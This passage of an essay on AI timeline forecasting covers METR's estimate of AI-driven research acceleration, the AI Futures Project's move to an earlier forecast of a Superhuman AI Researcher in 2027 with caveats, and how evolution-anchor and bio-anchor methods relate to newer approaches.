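Their newest forecast is earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that this contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months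 earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A change that large deserves some caution because it is based mainly on one estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

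Other forecasters expect AGI later. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

None of the AI Futures Project's three methods uses the evolution anchor. Like Cotra, the group expresses its requirement in effective compute, but it bases the amount on the performance of existing systems. Similarly, Epoch's alternative to the biological anchors bases its requirement on how deep learning improves with scale. Davidson's model is an exception because it grew out of Cotra's report, though Crox replaced its requirement with one based on what AI could already automate.

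The evolution anchor could still matter to people who expect deep learning to stall. Alexander says that dates beyond the 2040s now come mainly from people with that view. For them, the trends in task length and coding speed would stop being informative, and evolution would again be the only process known to have produced human intelligence from nothing. But they could no longer count on the algorithmic progress that brings 10^41 FLOP within reach by 2040, and would have to reduce the computation by making the evolutionary search itself more efficient.
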